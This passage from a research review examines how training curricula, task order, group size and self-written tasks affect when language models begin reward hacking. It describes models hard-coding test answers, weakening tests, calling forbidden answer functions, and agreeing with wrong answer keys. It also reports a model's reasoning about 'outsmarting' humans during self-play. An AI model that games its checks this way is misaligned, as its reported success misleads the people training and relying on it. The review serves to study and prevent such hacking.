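The simulator's predictions of median onset were off by 11.3% on average. When the researchers instead used five real runs of a recipe to predict the median of five others, the average error was 23.5%. The simulator was also better at ranking the recipes from early to late onset, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67. One recipe, with a lower learning rate, contributes zero error to both averages, probably because most of its runs never reached onset and the researchers assign such runs their final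 step as the onset. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

The 23.5% also shows how much chance affects when reward hacking starts. Two groups of five runs, identical except for their random seeds, could easily differ by a quarter in when it starts. The average error was 45% for an order that left the most hack-prone problems until last.

### Why the starting rate isn't enough

In these runs, a model with a higher hacking rate before training could take much longer to reach the onset of reward hacking than one with a lower rate. The order of the problems, the number of rollouts and the learning rate also affected when onset occurred, even with the same starting model.

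*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report from Prime Intellect, a company that provides AI training tools, found a closer connection in a simpler experiment. Llama 3.2, a model with about 1 billion parameters, wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the reward secretly favoured stories containing a particular word. The researchers repeated the experiment with different words.

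| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | Steps until half of stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Rarer words took longer, but even "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that training can find any hack the model sometimes produces, however rare. The three lowest rates are rough, though, because they match one, two and three appearances in 640 stories, so the true order of those words is uncertain.

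The two results are compatible. The story experiment used one prompt, and mainly the word changed. Deng and colleagues' models trained on hundreds of problems, and an average hacking rate doesn't show how the hacks are distributed among them. A model that hacks every attempt at one problem in fifty, and never hacks the others, has an average rate of 2%, but GRPO would learn nothing from that problem because every attempt has the same result. A model that hacks 2% of its attempts at every problem has the same average, but GRPO could learn from its hacks because the other attempts in their groups fail.

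Some of the risk may also be invisible in the model's outputs. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) describes a precursor that develops during training before any hacking appears. It includes the ability to judge whether an answer is correct and predict whether the checker will accept it. Two models with the same hacking rate could differ in this ability.

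### More rollouts per task

Deng and colleagues found that hacking could also begin earlier when they increased the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 32 or 64. They suggest that a model is more likely to come across a rare hack if it makes more attempts. For example, if the model hacks a problem 2% of the time, the probability of at least one hack is 28% in 16 rollouts (1 - 0.98^16) and 73% in 64.

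Discovery alone probably doesn't explain the effect for a hack this common. Each step covered 16 problems, so if 2% of rollouts on every problem were hacks, over 99% of steps would contain one even with 16 rollouts per problem. Discovery is a better explanation for rarer hacks. At a rate of 0.1%, going from 16 to 64 rollouts per problem raises the chance that a step contains a hack from 23% to 64%.

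Larger groups also strengthen the training signal for rare successes, because they raise the maximum advantage of a lone success from 3.9 with 16 rollouts to 7.9 with 64. Suppose the only solution that passes a problem is a hack that appears in 2% of rollouts. By Bay and Yearick's formula, the average push toward that hack is about 60% stronger with the larger group. For a problem with a 50% pass rate, the increase is about 3%. This calculation ignores the small reward for code that compiles.

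Onset is measured in steps, but a step with 64 rollouts per problem uses four times as many rollouts as a step with 16. If a run with 64 rollouts per problem reached onset in half as many steps, it would still have generated twice as many rollouts by that point. The result is as much a reason for caution about comparing runs by step count as about using large groups.

### Choosing an order by simulation

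Deng and colleagues compared eight orders of the same problems in their main test of curricula. Four were baselines: random, easiest first, most hack-prone first and most hack-prone last. They ranked the problems by the model's results before training. For the other four, they designed a larger set of orders by hand, simulated them, and used the four that looked most promising for real training.

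Under the four chosen task orders, hacking took over 96.6% later in training, on average, than under the baseline orders. Across all eight orders, the rank correlation between the simulated and real onset of hacking was 0.79.

The chosen orders also gave a 4.7% relative gain in honest accuracy, the share of rollouts that were correct without hacking. The researchers measured this before onset, as if the trainer had stopped when hacking emerged. Such a gain would raise an accuracy of 20% to 20.9%, which is modest for nearly twice as many steps, but delaying hacking didn't make the models worse at the task.

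This is the best evidence so far that order alone can change when hacking starts, because the model, problems and reward stayed the same. It is harder to say what made the chosen orders safer, since the paper doesn't describe how they arranged the problems. The 96.6% is also an average over all four baselines, and a trainer who currently shuffles the data would find the gain over random order alone more useful.

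Hacking began earlier under the easy-first order than under many alternatives, but this finding has a similar weakness, because four of the seven alternatives were chosen to delay hacking. The important comparison is with random order, and the paper doesn't report the size of that gap. The easy-first runs were at least fairly consistent. Using five of them to predict the median onset of the other five gave an average error of 9%, compared with 17% and 28% for two random orders.

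### Tasks that seed hacking elsewhere

The simulator can also estimate which problems lead to hacking on others. Deng and colleagues ranked the problems by their learned b values for hacking, which measure how much a reinforced hack on one problem raises the hacking rate on the rest. They showed programs from the top three problems for the printed-examples loophole. One was the grid-painting program. Another returned 0 when the input was 1 and otherwise returned the input unchanged. The third reversed a list of strings and each string in it, whatever the problem required.

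At first, many more rollouts passed the examples because of an ordinary mistake that the examples didn't expose than because of clear hard-coding. Hard-coding still became dominant later. This fits the earlier distinction between lenient tests and reliable loopholes, since copying the answers works on every problem with printed examples.

Counting hacks could therefore miss the problems that matter most. If only a few problems trigger hacking, an adaptive curriculum that happened to favour them could do disproportionate harm, and one that avoided them could delay hacking considerably. However, the ranking comes from a fitted simulator. The paper reports real training runs for the chosen orders, but none that removed the three problems to test whether that changed when hacking began.

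Hacking may also spread less easily when loopholes vary. In the SimHack environments, one trick worked everywhere. EleutherAI's progress report *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The group had more trouble than expected getting models to learn hacking through reinforcement learning. It suspects that Qwen3 models tend not to carry a readiness to hack from one coding problem to another. In experiments with supervised training, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily.

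When the flaws in the tests are accidental, reward hacking may not take over at all, in which case task order can't make it happen sooner. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained models for 400 steps on either ordinary or repaired tests, with five random seeds for each. The models trained on repaired tests finished 0.2 percentage points ahead on held-out problems, and the study ruled out a gap larger than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The loopholes deliberately planted in SimHack are closer to the worst case.

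### Do honest solutions hold hacking back?

Deng and colleagues suggest that the easy-first result occurs because correct solutions to the late, hard problems are too rare to compete with a hack the model has already discovered, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

Every order contains the same problems, so the explanation depends on problems of similar difficulty being grouped together. Suppose a model hacks in 5% of its attempts at every problem, and solves the problem properly in 60% of attempts at the easy half and 5% at the hard half. By the formula for large groups in the previous section, hacking gets 8% of the reinforcement for successes on the easy problems and 50% on the hard ones. A random order keeps the share at about 24%. An easy-first order starts at 8% but later gives the model a long stretch at 50%, when its hacking rate has probably risen. But practice on easy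 problems might make the model better at solving hard ones, which would reduce hacking's share.

Other experiments support the idea that honest success delays hacking. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with a nearly identical missing-function loophole. When they replaced some hard problems with easier ones, hacking began about 70 steps later and took over in 60% of runs instead of all of them. This experiment changed the mix of problems but not their order. Together with the SimHack result, it suggests easy problems may help more when spread through training than when placed first.

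The timing in *Countdown-Code* also fits. Khalifa and colleagues report that cheating rose sharply when the rate of honest solutions levelled off in two models and when it fell in two others. The plateaus are more informative than the falls, because hacking could have caused the falls by displacing honest solutions.

Prime Intellect tested difficulty more directly. The 1-billion-parameter model had to write short texts that met a list of requirements, such as exactly five sentences and no commas. The reward was a weighted sum of a visible score for the requirements and a hidden bonus for the word "silver". The researchers changed how the visible score worked.

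| How the visible score worked | Visible score during training | Steps until half of texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All requirements had to be met at once | Near 0 throughout | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement counted | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Meeting any one requirement was enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

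Reward hacking started earliest when the honest task was too hard for the model, as the competition explanation predicts. It also started fairly early when the task was trivial. If every text gets full marks for the requirements, only the hidden word makes rewards differ between rollouts, so it determines the advantages.

That second effect probably doesn't apply to the SimHack runs. Prime Intellect's model could earn more by adding "silver" to a perfect text, whereas a correct program in SimHack already earned the full reward, so a hack couldn't increase it. The safety of easy tasks therefore depends on whether a hack replaces honest work or adds to it. Prime Intellect also gives only one figure per setting, and it changed the scoring rule rather than the choice of tasks.

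In these runs, the variation in the hidden bonus within a group peaked within two steps of the hack taking off, when between 34% and 58% of texts contained the word. A selector that favours tasks with varied rewards, as *Goldilocks RL* does, could therefore give a hackable task the most weight just as the hack was spreading. This is an inference, because Prime Intellect did not use such a selector.

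Hard tasks may also lead to hacking for reasons other than competition. *Breaking Bad* (2026) measured internal activity associated with a task going badly and found that it rose during an attempt until the model hacked. In one test, a Qwen model working on competitive programming problems could call a forbidden function that returned the answer. This activity was higher in attempts that ended with the model using the function, though there were only five such attempts.

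Under that account, difficulty makes models try more hacks, whereas under the competition explanation it makes training reinforce the hacks more. Both could be true. The first is less likely to explain the SimHack results, because Deng and colleagues switched off Qwen3's thinking mode and limited each response to 1,536 tokens, which left little room for such a signal to build up. For the same reason, the SimHack runs may not show how order affects models that reason at length before writing code.

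### Two curricula with less hacking

Two studies report less hacking in models trained with a curriculum, though both changed several things at once.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short stories. A frozen copy of the starting model compared pairs of stories and picked the better one on a given criterion, such as plot or dialogue. Training began with one criterion and added another every 100 steps, up to 13. The newest criterion always carried half the weight.

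The researchers compared the curriculum with a fixed rubric, where a judge scored each story on all the criteria from the start. They used repeated phrases as a sign of reward hacking, because a model can exploit a judge that overlooks repetition. The repetition score was 11.51 before training, 13.58 after training with the fixed rubric and 7.52 after training with the curriculum. Some stories from the fixed-rubric model also contained stray non-English text.

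The main difficulty is that the curriculum model learned from pairwise comparisons and the fixed-rubric model from absolute scores. Testing the two changes separately suggests that the comparisons account for much of the improvement in story quality. On one benchmark, judged by GPT-5.2, the fixed-rubric model beat the starting model 57.5% of the time. Adding only the curriculum gave 55.7%, adding only pairwise comparisons gave 69.6%, and adding both gave 73.9%. Motwani and colleagues don't report repetition scores for the versions with a single change, but they do report that the model's outputs quickly became less varied without the curriculum, so the curriculum may well have helped to limit repetition.

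This curriculum also changed the reward over time, not the choice of tasks, and it ran on a fixed timetable, so it wasn't adaptive either. Still, in one supporting experiment, stories from a model trained on a single criterion for 200 steps kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. Switching criteria at that point could prevent the model from exploiting one narrow target. Three random orders of the criteria worked about as well as the planned order or better, so in this case changing the target seems to matter more than the order of the changes.

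The other study, *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning* (Deng, Du and colleagues, 2026), trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about images, working from easy problems to hard ones. The method also identified the critical steps in each worked solution by giving the model longer and longer portions of it and picking the steps that most changed the chance of a correct answer. The model then practised continuing from just before those steps. The method repeated the search as the model improved, so this part of the curriculum was adaptive.

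Ten human experts reviewed 500 answers from each of four tests. They counted an answer as reward hacking if it was correct but most of them found clear errors or shortcuts in the reasoning. On average, the hacking rate was between 2.5% and 4.7% lower than for two other reasoning models, Vision-R1 and R1-OneVision. The paper doesn't give the rates themselves or say whether the differences are in percentage points. If they are, and about one answer in ten was a hack, a difference of 2.5 points on one test could easily be due to chance.

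Other research groups built the two comparison models with different data and methods, so the curriculum is only one of many differences. The new method also rewarded correct reasoning steps, which discourages flawed reasoning regardless of task order. The researchers had also converted all multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones to reduce reward hacking. Their definition of reward hacking differs from SimHack's, because a model that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning has not necessarily exploited a flaw in the checker.

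### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared adaptive with uniform sampling while measuring reward hacking. The SimHack comparison used only task orders fixed before training, so it can show that order matters, but not what happens when the model's hacks raise its pass rates and so change which tasks it sees next.

Two studies use part of this design. *DeliveryGym* (2026), which trains agents to work delivery shifts, compared an adaptive curriculum with uniform sampling, a static curriculum and random targeting. The adaptive curriculum raised earnings by 18% and compliance with traffic rules by 16 percentage points over uniform sampling. This suggests that an adaptive curriculum can increase reward without worsening conduct. But the reward covered safety in every condition, and the curriculum focused practice on the agent's weaknesses, so better compliance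 was an intended result.

*FrogNano* (2026) monitored hacking while generating new coding tasks to suit each version of a model. Hacking attempts stayed at or below 3%, and most of the confirmed ones involved trying to weaken the tests. The training system blocked them all, so they earned no reward. The experiment therefore can't show whether the curriculum would have amplified successful hacks.

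The SimHack data could provide a first test of whether adaptive sampling changes when reward hacking starts. The simulator tracks how often the model solves and hacks each problem, and the sum of the two approximates the pass rate that an adaptive sampler would use. Researchers could use simulated pass rates to select each batch and compare the results with those under random order, which would take almost no compute. They would still need real runs to check the answer, because the simulator was trained on runs with a fixed order. At about 49 processor-hours per run of the larger model, ten runs with each sampler would take roughly 1,000 processor-hours, about a ninth of what Deng and colleagues have already used.

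## When a model writes its own training tasks

An adaptive sampler can only choose among tasks that already exist. Several recent systems instead train one copy of a language model, the proposer, to write tasks for another copy, the solver. The proposer gets the most reward when the solver succeeds some of the time, so the tasks should get harder as the solver improves. PAIRED's maze-building adversary was rewarded in a similar way, but a language model can write almost any task, including a broken one.

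### How the proposer earns its reward

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses short Python programs as tasks. In one type of task, the proposer writes a program and an input, Python runs the program to find the output, and the solver has to predict that output from the code.

A single model acts as both the proposer, which writes tasks, and the solver, which attempts each one eight times. The proposer's reward is the fraction of attempts that fail, or zero if they all succeed or all fail. For example, if the solver correctly predicts a program's output in two of eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.75. The solver's reward is 1 for each correct prediction. The next update trains the model in both roles, and the program is added to a store of past tasks. In later rounds, the proposer's prompt includes examples from this store and an instruction to write something different.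 This method raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and maths tests from 40.2% to 50.4% without any human-written training tasks.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start two separate models from the same base and have the proposer write maths questions. No program can check the answers, so the solver attempts each question ten times and its most common answer becomes the answer key. If s is now the share of attempts that match the key, the proposer earns

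1 - 2 × |s - 0.5|

minus a penalty for repetition. Suppose five of the ten attempts give 12, three give 15 and two give other numbers. The key is 12, s is 50% and the reward is 1. If the question is one of four near-copies in a batch of 128, the penalty is 4/128, which leaves 0.97.

After five updates, the proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the trainer keeps those for which three to seven of the ten attempts match the key. The solver then trains on these questions and earns a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the key. If the correct answer in the example is 15, the solver is rewarded for repeating the mistake.

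Two systems get their answer keys elsewhere. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the proposer writes questions and answers from documents, and the solver must find the answers by searching. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen et al., 2026), the proposer writes theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores each theorem for clarity and for relevance to a problem the solver hasn't yet solved.

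| System | Proposer's reward | Success rate that pays most | Source of the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 1 - s | 1 in 8 | Python |
| R-Zero | 1 - 2 × (distance of s from 0.5), minus repetition penalty | 5 in 10 | Solver's most common answer |
| Dr. Zero | (5 - k)/4, for k matches in 5 attempts | 1 in 5 | Proposer |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | (1 - s) × Guide's score | 1 in 8 | Lean's proof checker |

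All four give no reward for writing a task that the solver always solves. Absolute Zero, Dr. Zero and Self-Guided Self-Play also give none for a task it never solves.

### What a 50% success rate can hide

Suppose the solver gives the expected answer in half of its attempts at each of these questions:

- a hard geometry problem, which it solves when it avoids an arithmetic slip
- an ambiguous question, such as how many days there are from 1 March to 8 March (7 or 8, depending on whether both ends count)
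- a question with a wrong answer key, on which it makes the same mistake as the key half the time
- a true-or-false question that it can only guess.

R-Zero's formula gives all four a reward of 1, and Absolute Zero's would give 0.5 to any that passed its checks, even though only the geometry problem teaches the intended skill.

A fixed pool can contain the same faults, but only a limited number of them. Suppose 10 tasks in a pool of 1,000 are flawed, and all 10 have a 50% success rate, as do 99 of the 990 sound tasks. A filter that keeps only tasks with that rate raises the flawed share from 1% to 9%, but the number of flawed tasks stays at 10. A proposer that writes tasks in the same proportions earns full reward for every flawed task but for only one in ten sound tasks. Training therefore makes flawed tasks more common in the next batch, and there is no fixed limit on how many the proposer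 can write.

### Answer keys that get worse

Huang and colleagues measured how often R-Zero's answer keys were correct, using first GPT-4o and then Gemini as the judge. They also tried a version in which one model both wrote and solved the tasks. The results are for a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Round | Correct keys (GPT-4o) | Correct keys (Gemini) | Maths score | Correct keys, one model | Maths score, one model |
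|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71% | 48.1 | 63% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 48.4 | 47% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 49.1 | 33% | 45.6 |
| 4 | Not reported | 42% | 46.5 | 34% | 43.9 |

The judges disagree about the level but agree that it declined. One cause is that the questions became harder. The first-round solver answered 59% of first-round questions correctly but only 47% of third-round ones. The reward probably also contributes, because it favours questions that split the solver's vote, and a split vote is weak evidence that the winning answer is correct.

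Wrong answer keys can't fully explain the falling scores. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to get worse after the first round, when 71% of its keys were correct, while the larger model kept improving until only 49% of its keys were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-written data also reduces variety and amplifies a model's biases.

*Learning What to Practice* (2026) reports a similar decline in a different system, from 83% correct answer keys to 65% over five rounds. Keeping a memory of why the solver made errors raised accuracy on the fifth-round questions to 72%. With the memory, maths scores peaked in the fifth round instead of the third, but still fell afterwards. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), such systems commonly improve early, then plateau and decline. A small amount of human input may help, as *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs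 with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) reports less drift with it.

### Checking tasks by running them

Absolute Zero doesn't need to vote on answers because it gets them by running Python code. Before accepting a program, the system runs it twice to check that it works and that its output stays the same. It also bans certain modules, including the one for random numbers. Two runs alone would be a weak test, because a program that tossed a fair coin would pass half the time. Ten runs would catch it 99.8% of the time.

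Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested the effect of switching such checks off. Before training, their 4-billion-parameter model correctly predicted the output of about 14% of test programs. Training with the checks on raised this to 67–71%, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreeing with its own other answers. With the checks off, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward they tried, including one based on Python's output. The task pool had filled with programs whose output depended on accidents, such as the order in which Python stored data, so even Python's output was unreliable as an answer.

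Removing the checks did much less harm in a simpler language where every program has exactly one output. Accuracy stayed near its starting level when the solver was rewarded for matching the true output, but fell when it was rewarded for agreeing with itself.

The proposer in these experiments may have been unusually prone to writing bad programs. Its reward was 1 - s, with no exception for tasks the solver never solves, so a completely unpredictable program earned the maximum reward, whereas Absolute Zero would have given it zero.

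Pu and colleagues also let some invalid programs through in runs that used the self-agreement reward. Admitting 20% of them lowered accuracy by about two points, but admitting 40% reduced it to 0.4%. The training data already showed a problem at 5%, when the solver's agreement with itself exceeded its true accuracy by 44 percentage points, up from 16 with strict checks.

*EVE* (2026) extends the approach to questions about images. It uses code to transform the images, and the code also supplies the answers. The method improved results on eight benchmarks, but it only suits tasks that code can generate and check.

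### Valid tasks that teach little

Checking answers correctly doesn't ensure that the tasks are worth training on. Lean rejects every faulty proof, yet Bailey and colleagues found that their proposer learned to write poor theorems when they removed the Guide. More than 80% of the theorems eventually had either/or conclusions, compared with under 10% of the target problems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. Compared with the full system, the solver proved more of the proposer's theorems but solved fewer of the target problems. Long either/or statements may be an easy way to produce the difficulty that earns reward.

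The Guide kept the theorems close to normal in form but improved the solver's skill only modestly. The researchers estimate that the solver would eventually solve 67.1% of the target problems with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and they treat gaps below 1.1 points with caution. Linking each new theorem to an unsolved problem seems to matter more. With neither the link nor the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the target problems. The experiment didn't measure whether the odd theorems changed how the solver reasoned.

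Trainers can remove the incentive to write poor tasks by not training the proposer. This lowered Absolute Zero's average accuracy by 1.4 points. In R-Zero, it lowered maths scores by 4.9 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.6 for an 8-billion-parameter one. When Bailey and colleagues froze their proposer, the solver soon mastered most of the tasks the proposer could write.

Rewarding variety helps, but variety is hard to measure. R-Zero's average maths score fell from 49.1 to 45.8 when the repetition penalty was removed. That penalty compares only the wording of questions in the same batch, and *R-Diverse* (2026) notes that a proposer can avoid such a penalty by returning to old topics in later batches or testing the same skill in new words. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the variety of proposed problems stalled early, and that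 standard word-based measures missed this. Sustaining variety improved an 8-billion-parameter solver by 4.4 points on average. In Absolute Zero, variety in program structure and answers rose during training, but those measures could also miss repetition of the same skills.

Other designs reward the proposer for different things. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards it when the update that a new task would produce points in a similar direction to the update from a set of reference problems. This reward depends on an update's direction, which success rates don't measure, and it outperformed Absolute Zero's reward. However, the proposer learned to copy reference problems when its prompt included them, and extra weight for novelty reduced the copying but didn't eliminate it. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) calculates the reward by multiplying scores for a problem's validity,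 its structure and the correctness of its accompanying code. This also outperformed a reward based on success rates.

### A troubling line of reasoning

Zhao and colleagues describe an "uh-oh moment" while training a version of Absolute Zero based on Llama-3.1-8B. At step 132, the model wrote a plan for a "ludicrous and convoluted" Python function, with the stated aim of "outsmart[ing] all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They report several instances of worrying reasoning from this model and say that such systems still need oversight.

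When the model wrote this passage, it was following instructions to create a difficult puzzle for a "test subject" in an exercise described as an I.Q. test. Its reward increased as the solver failed more often, as long as the solver sometimes succeeded. Talk of outsmarting others fits that assignment, so the passage is weak evidence that the model would show the same disposition elsewhere.

But the same model also learns to solve tasks, and an adversarial style that training reinforces in one role could spread to the other. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often such reasoning occurred before and after training, or whether it appeared outside the training tasks. Without those comparisons, we can't tell whether the self-written curriculum caused the reasoning.

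### Errors that pass from one model to the next

Basing questions on documents gives the proposer material from outside the model. *SPICE* (2025) reports that this approach produced gains of 8.9% in maths and 9.8% in general reasoning, and outperformed self-play without documents. *WIST*, which uses the open web, typically outperformed both self-play without documents and self-play with a fixed set of documents. But a proposer can still misread a document and write a wrong answer key.

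Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Frontiers*, used GPT-6 Astra to check Dr. Zero's answer keys and the solver's answers against the source documents. In the first round, fewer than 0.5% of the solver's answers matched a wrong key. By the third, this had risen to 6.1% for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.8% for a 9-billion-parameter one. The researchers call this "co-cheating", but don't suggest that the two roles coordinate intentionally.

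Dr. Zero's reward formula helps explain the rise. The proposer usually gets no reward for a question with a wrong answer key, because none of the solver's attempts match the key. But once the solver has trained on the same mistake, it can match the wrong key, and one match in five attempts gives the proposer the maximum reward.

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they asked the model each question three times with the document and three times without it, and kept the question only if the two majority answers matched. False agreement fell, but only to 5.7% and 7.2%. In the second, CrossFit, they divided the documents into two groups and used a solver trained on one group to score questions from the other. False agreement fell to 3.0% and 3.7%, and average accuracy on seven search tests was more than eight points higher than with the original method.

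They also compared differently trained solvers on 3,000 saved questions. A separate solver trained on questions from the same documents agreed with wrong answer keys about as often as the original (6.4% and 8.7% of the time at the two model sizes). Solvers trained only on other documents did so 0.4% and 0.1% of the time. A new model can therefore pick up a predecessor's errors from the training data, even if it never proposed questions itself.

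In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, a few hacks among o4-mini's worked examples were enough to make another model prone to hacking after reinforcement learning, which suggests that hacks can also pass between models. But those examples were solutions, not tasks, and the errors in Dr. Zero were factual mistakes. Neither experiment tests whether a model that has learned to exploit flawed tests would write similar flaws into its successor's tasks, or overlook them when checking others' tasks.

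## How task selection changes reasoning strategies

Most checkers for maths problems test only the final answer, so a model earns the same reward whether it finds an angle by using coordinates, by using symmetry or by guessing luckily. A curriculum could therefore change how a model reaches its answers without teaching it to cheat or altering its values. This change is often a harmless by-product of skill, since few users mind which of two sound methods a model uses. It matters more when it affects how much compute an answer takes or how far users can trust the answer.

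### Why one method crowds out the others

*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) describes a failure called strategy collapse, in which a model loses all but one of its ways of solving a problem. The paper defines two rollouts as belonging to the same strategy if reinforcing one makes the other more likely and if both react almost identically to updates from other rollouts. In practice, the strategies defined this way roughly match methods that a person would recognise.

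Their analysis leads to a version of the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how fitter types spread through a population. Leaving out some detail, it is

change in share = learning rate × share × (fitness - average fitness) + noise.

An approach's fitness is the total push towards it from the model's attempts at all the training problems. The paper derives this equation for rollouts within a single strategy and argues that whole strategies compete similarly.

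A model can stop using a method on a problem even if that method always gives the right answer, because practice on other problems strengthens a different method. Huang and colleagues expect training to make models favour general methods, such as brute computation, and stop using correct methods that are difficult and specific to one field.

Under certain assumptions about the learning rate and response length, they prove that GRPO and two related algorithms end up putting nearly all the probability for each problem on one strategy. They also prove that a model needs a minimum number of strategies to stay accurate on varied problems, and conclude that accuracy must eventually collapse. In their experiments, the accuracy of both Qwen and Phi models improved for a while, then fell abruptly. Penalties for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent this.

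Such a collapse is probably not inevitable. In the *Goldilocks RL* experiments, plain GRPO ran for at least 13,400 steps and still finished with about 40% accuracy, although that doesn't show how many reasoning methods the model still used.

The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, has another model write four short descriptions of possible methods for each problem. The model in training attempts the problem with each of them. A penalty then holds back any method whose correct solutions are becoming more probable faster than those of the others. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 56.7% on a 2026 mathematics contest, compared with 43.3% for the best standard recipe. The difference is only four problems out of 30, but Mesh Learning also came first in the other seven combinations of model and test in the main comparison. The descriptions helped little or not at all without the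 penalty, so the benefit seems to come from keeping the methods in balance.

### What a different mix of tasks could do

Huang and colleagues didn't vary how they selected tasks, so what follows is inferred from their equation. Fitness is an average over the training problems, and a curriculum changes which problems count towards that average. Suppose each geometry problem pushes the model towards coordinates with a strength of 0.1 and towards symmetry with a strength of 0.6, while every other problem pushes it towards coordinates with a strength of 0.2 and doesn't push it towards symmetry.

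| Geometry's share of training | Fitness of coordinates | Fitness of symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.12 |

If a difficulty band excluded enough geometry problems to halve their share of the training problems, training would favour coordinates instead of symmetry. With a learning rate of 0.1 and both methods used equally at the start, the model would use coordinates in about 95% of attempts after 500 steps, even on problems that both methods always solve.

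Bringing the geometry problems back might not reverse this. A method used in 0.1% of attempts appears in fewer than 2% of groups of 16, so training could rarely reinforce it. But a narrower mix could also protect specialised methods. Once a general method solves most problems reliably, an adaptive filter drops those problems, and the ones that remain may need a different method. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) similarly finds, in a simplified model of learning, that the value of a curriculum depends on how rare rewards are and which strategies compete.

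A selector could also measure variety directly. *PuzzleCraft* (2025), a curriculum for models that solve visual puzzles, combines the usual difficulty score with a measure of how much the model's solutions differ. It gives less weight to puzzles where the rollouts converge on one solution, even if the pass rate is close to 50%.

### One attempt and many attempts

Researchers often measure variety by Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem with pass rate p, Pass@k equals 1 - (1-p)^k. A problem the model solves 1% of the time has a Pass@256 of 92%. If training reduces the pass rate to 0.1%, Pass@256 falls to 23%, although accuracy on a single attempt falls by only 0.9 percentage points.

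In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 7,500 maths problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average accuracy on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

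To find out which tasks caused the loss, they restricted updates to problems with a given number of successes in eight rollouts. Using only problems with no successes raised Pass@256 above its level before training. Using problems with higher pass rates tended to lower it, and the decline grew with the pass rate. Under GRPO, the model would have learned nothing from problems with no successes, but this experiment gave failures a reward of -1, which pushed the model away from its wrong attempts.

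They also compared training on everything with two forms of adaptive selection. All figures are percentages.

| Training | OlympiadBench, 1 attempt | OlympiadBench, 256 attempts | MinervaMath, 1 attempt | MinervaMath, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| All problems, 20 passes | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| All problems, 5 passes | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
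| Without problems solved at least 6 times in 8 | 37.9 | 77.2 | 35.0 | 80.8 |
| Weighted towards rarely solved problems | 37.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 81.1 |

Dropping the easy problems recovered most of the lost variety but lowered single-attempt accuracy by up to four points. Stopping training early had a similar effect. A curriculum centred on a 50% pass rate might preserve less variety because it also drops the unsolved problems, which were the only ones that raised Pass@256 when used alone.

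*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a 3-billion-parameter model. Its Pass@128 on OlympiadBench fell from 68.8% to 66.4% after 512 steps on easy problems, but rose to 69.9% after 512 steps on hard ones. On MinervaMath, training on hard problems lowered Pass@128 by about one point, and training on easy problems lowered it by nearly five. When the hard training was extended to 2,048 steps, the model kept improving on problems it had never solved before training, but it forgot easier ones and its overall Pass@128 fell.

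Models may need concentrated practice to learn some new methods. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that models can suddenly learn to solve unsolved problems after hundreds or thousands of training steps, and that large mixed pools of problems reduce the practice each problem gets. A filter that removes unsolved problems could end training on them before the model learns to solve them.

Giving up some variety for higher accuracy is a good trade for someone who asks a question once, but a worse one for someone who generates hundreds of candidate proofs and keeps whichever passes a checker. Majority voting could also become less reliable, since attempts that share a method are likely to share its mistakes.

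### Response length

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DARE*, deliberately train a model to be brief on easy problems and to work longer on hard ones. Their method estimates how often the model currently fails each problem and adjusts the reward in two cases:

- If it fails less than 30% of the time, a correct answer earns 1 - λwL/M.
- If it fails more than 80% of the time, a wrong answer earns λwL/M.

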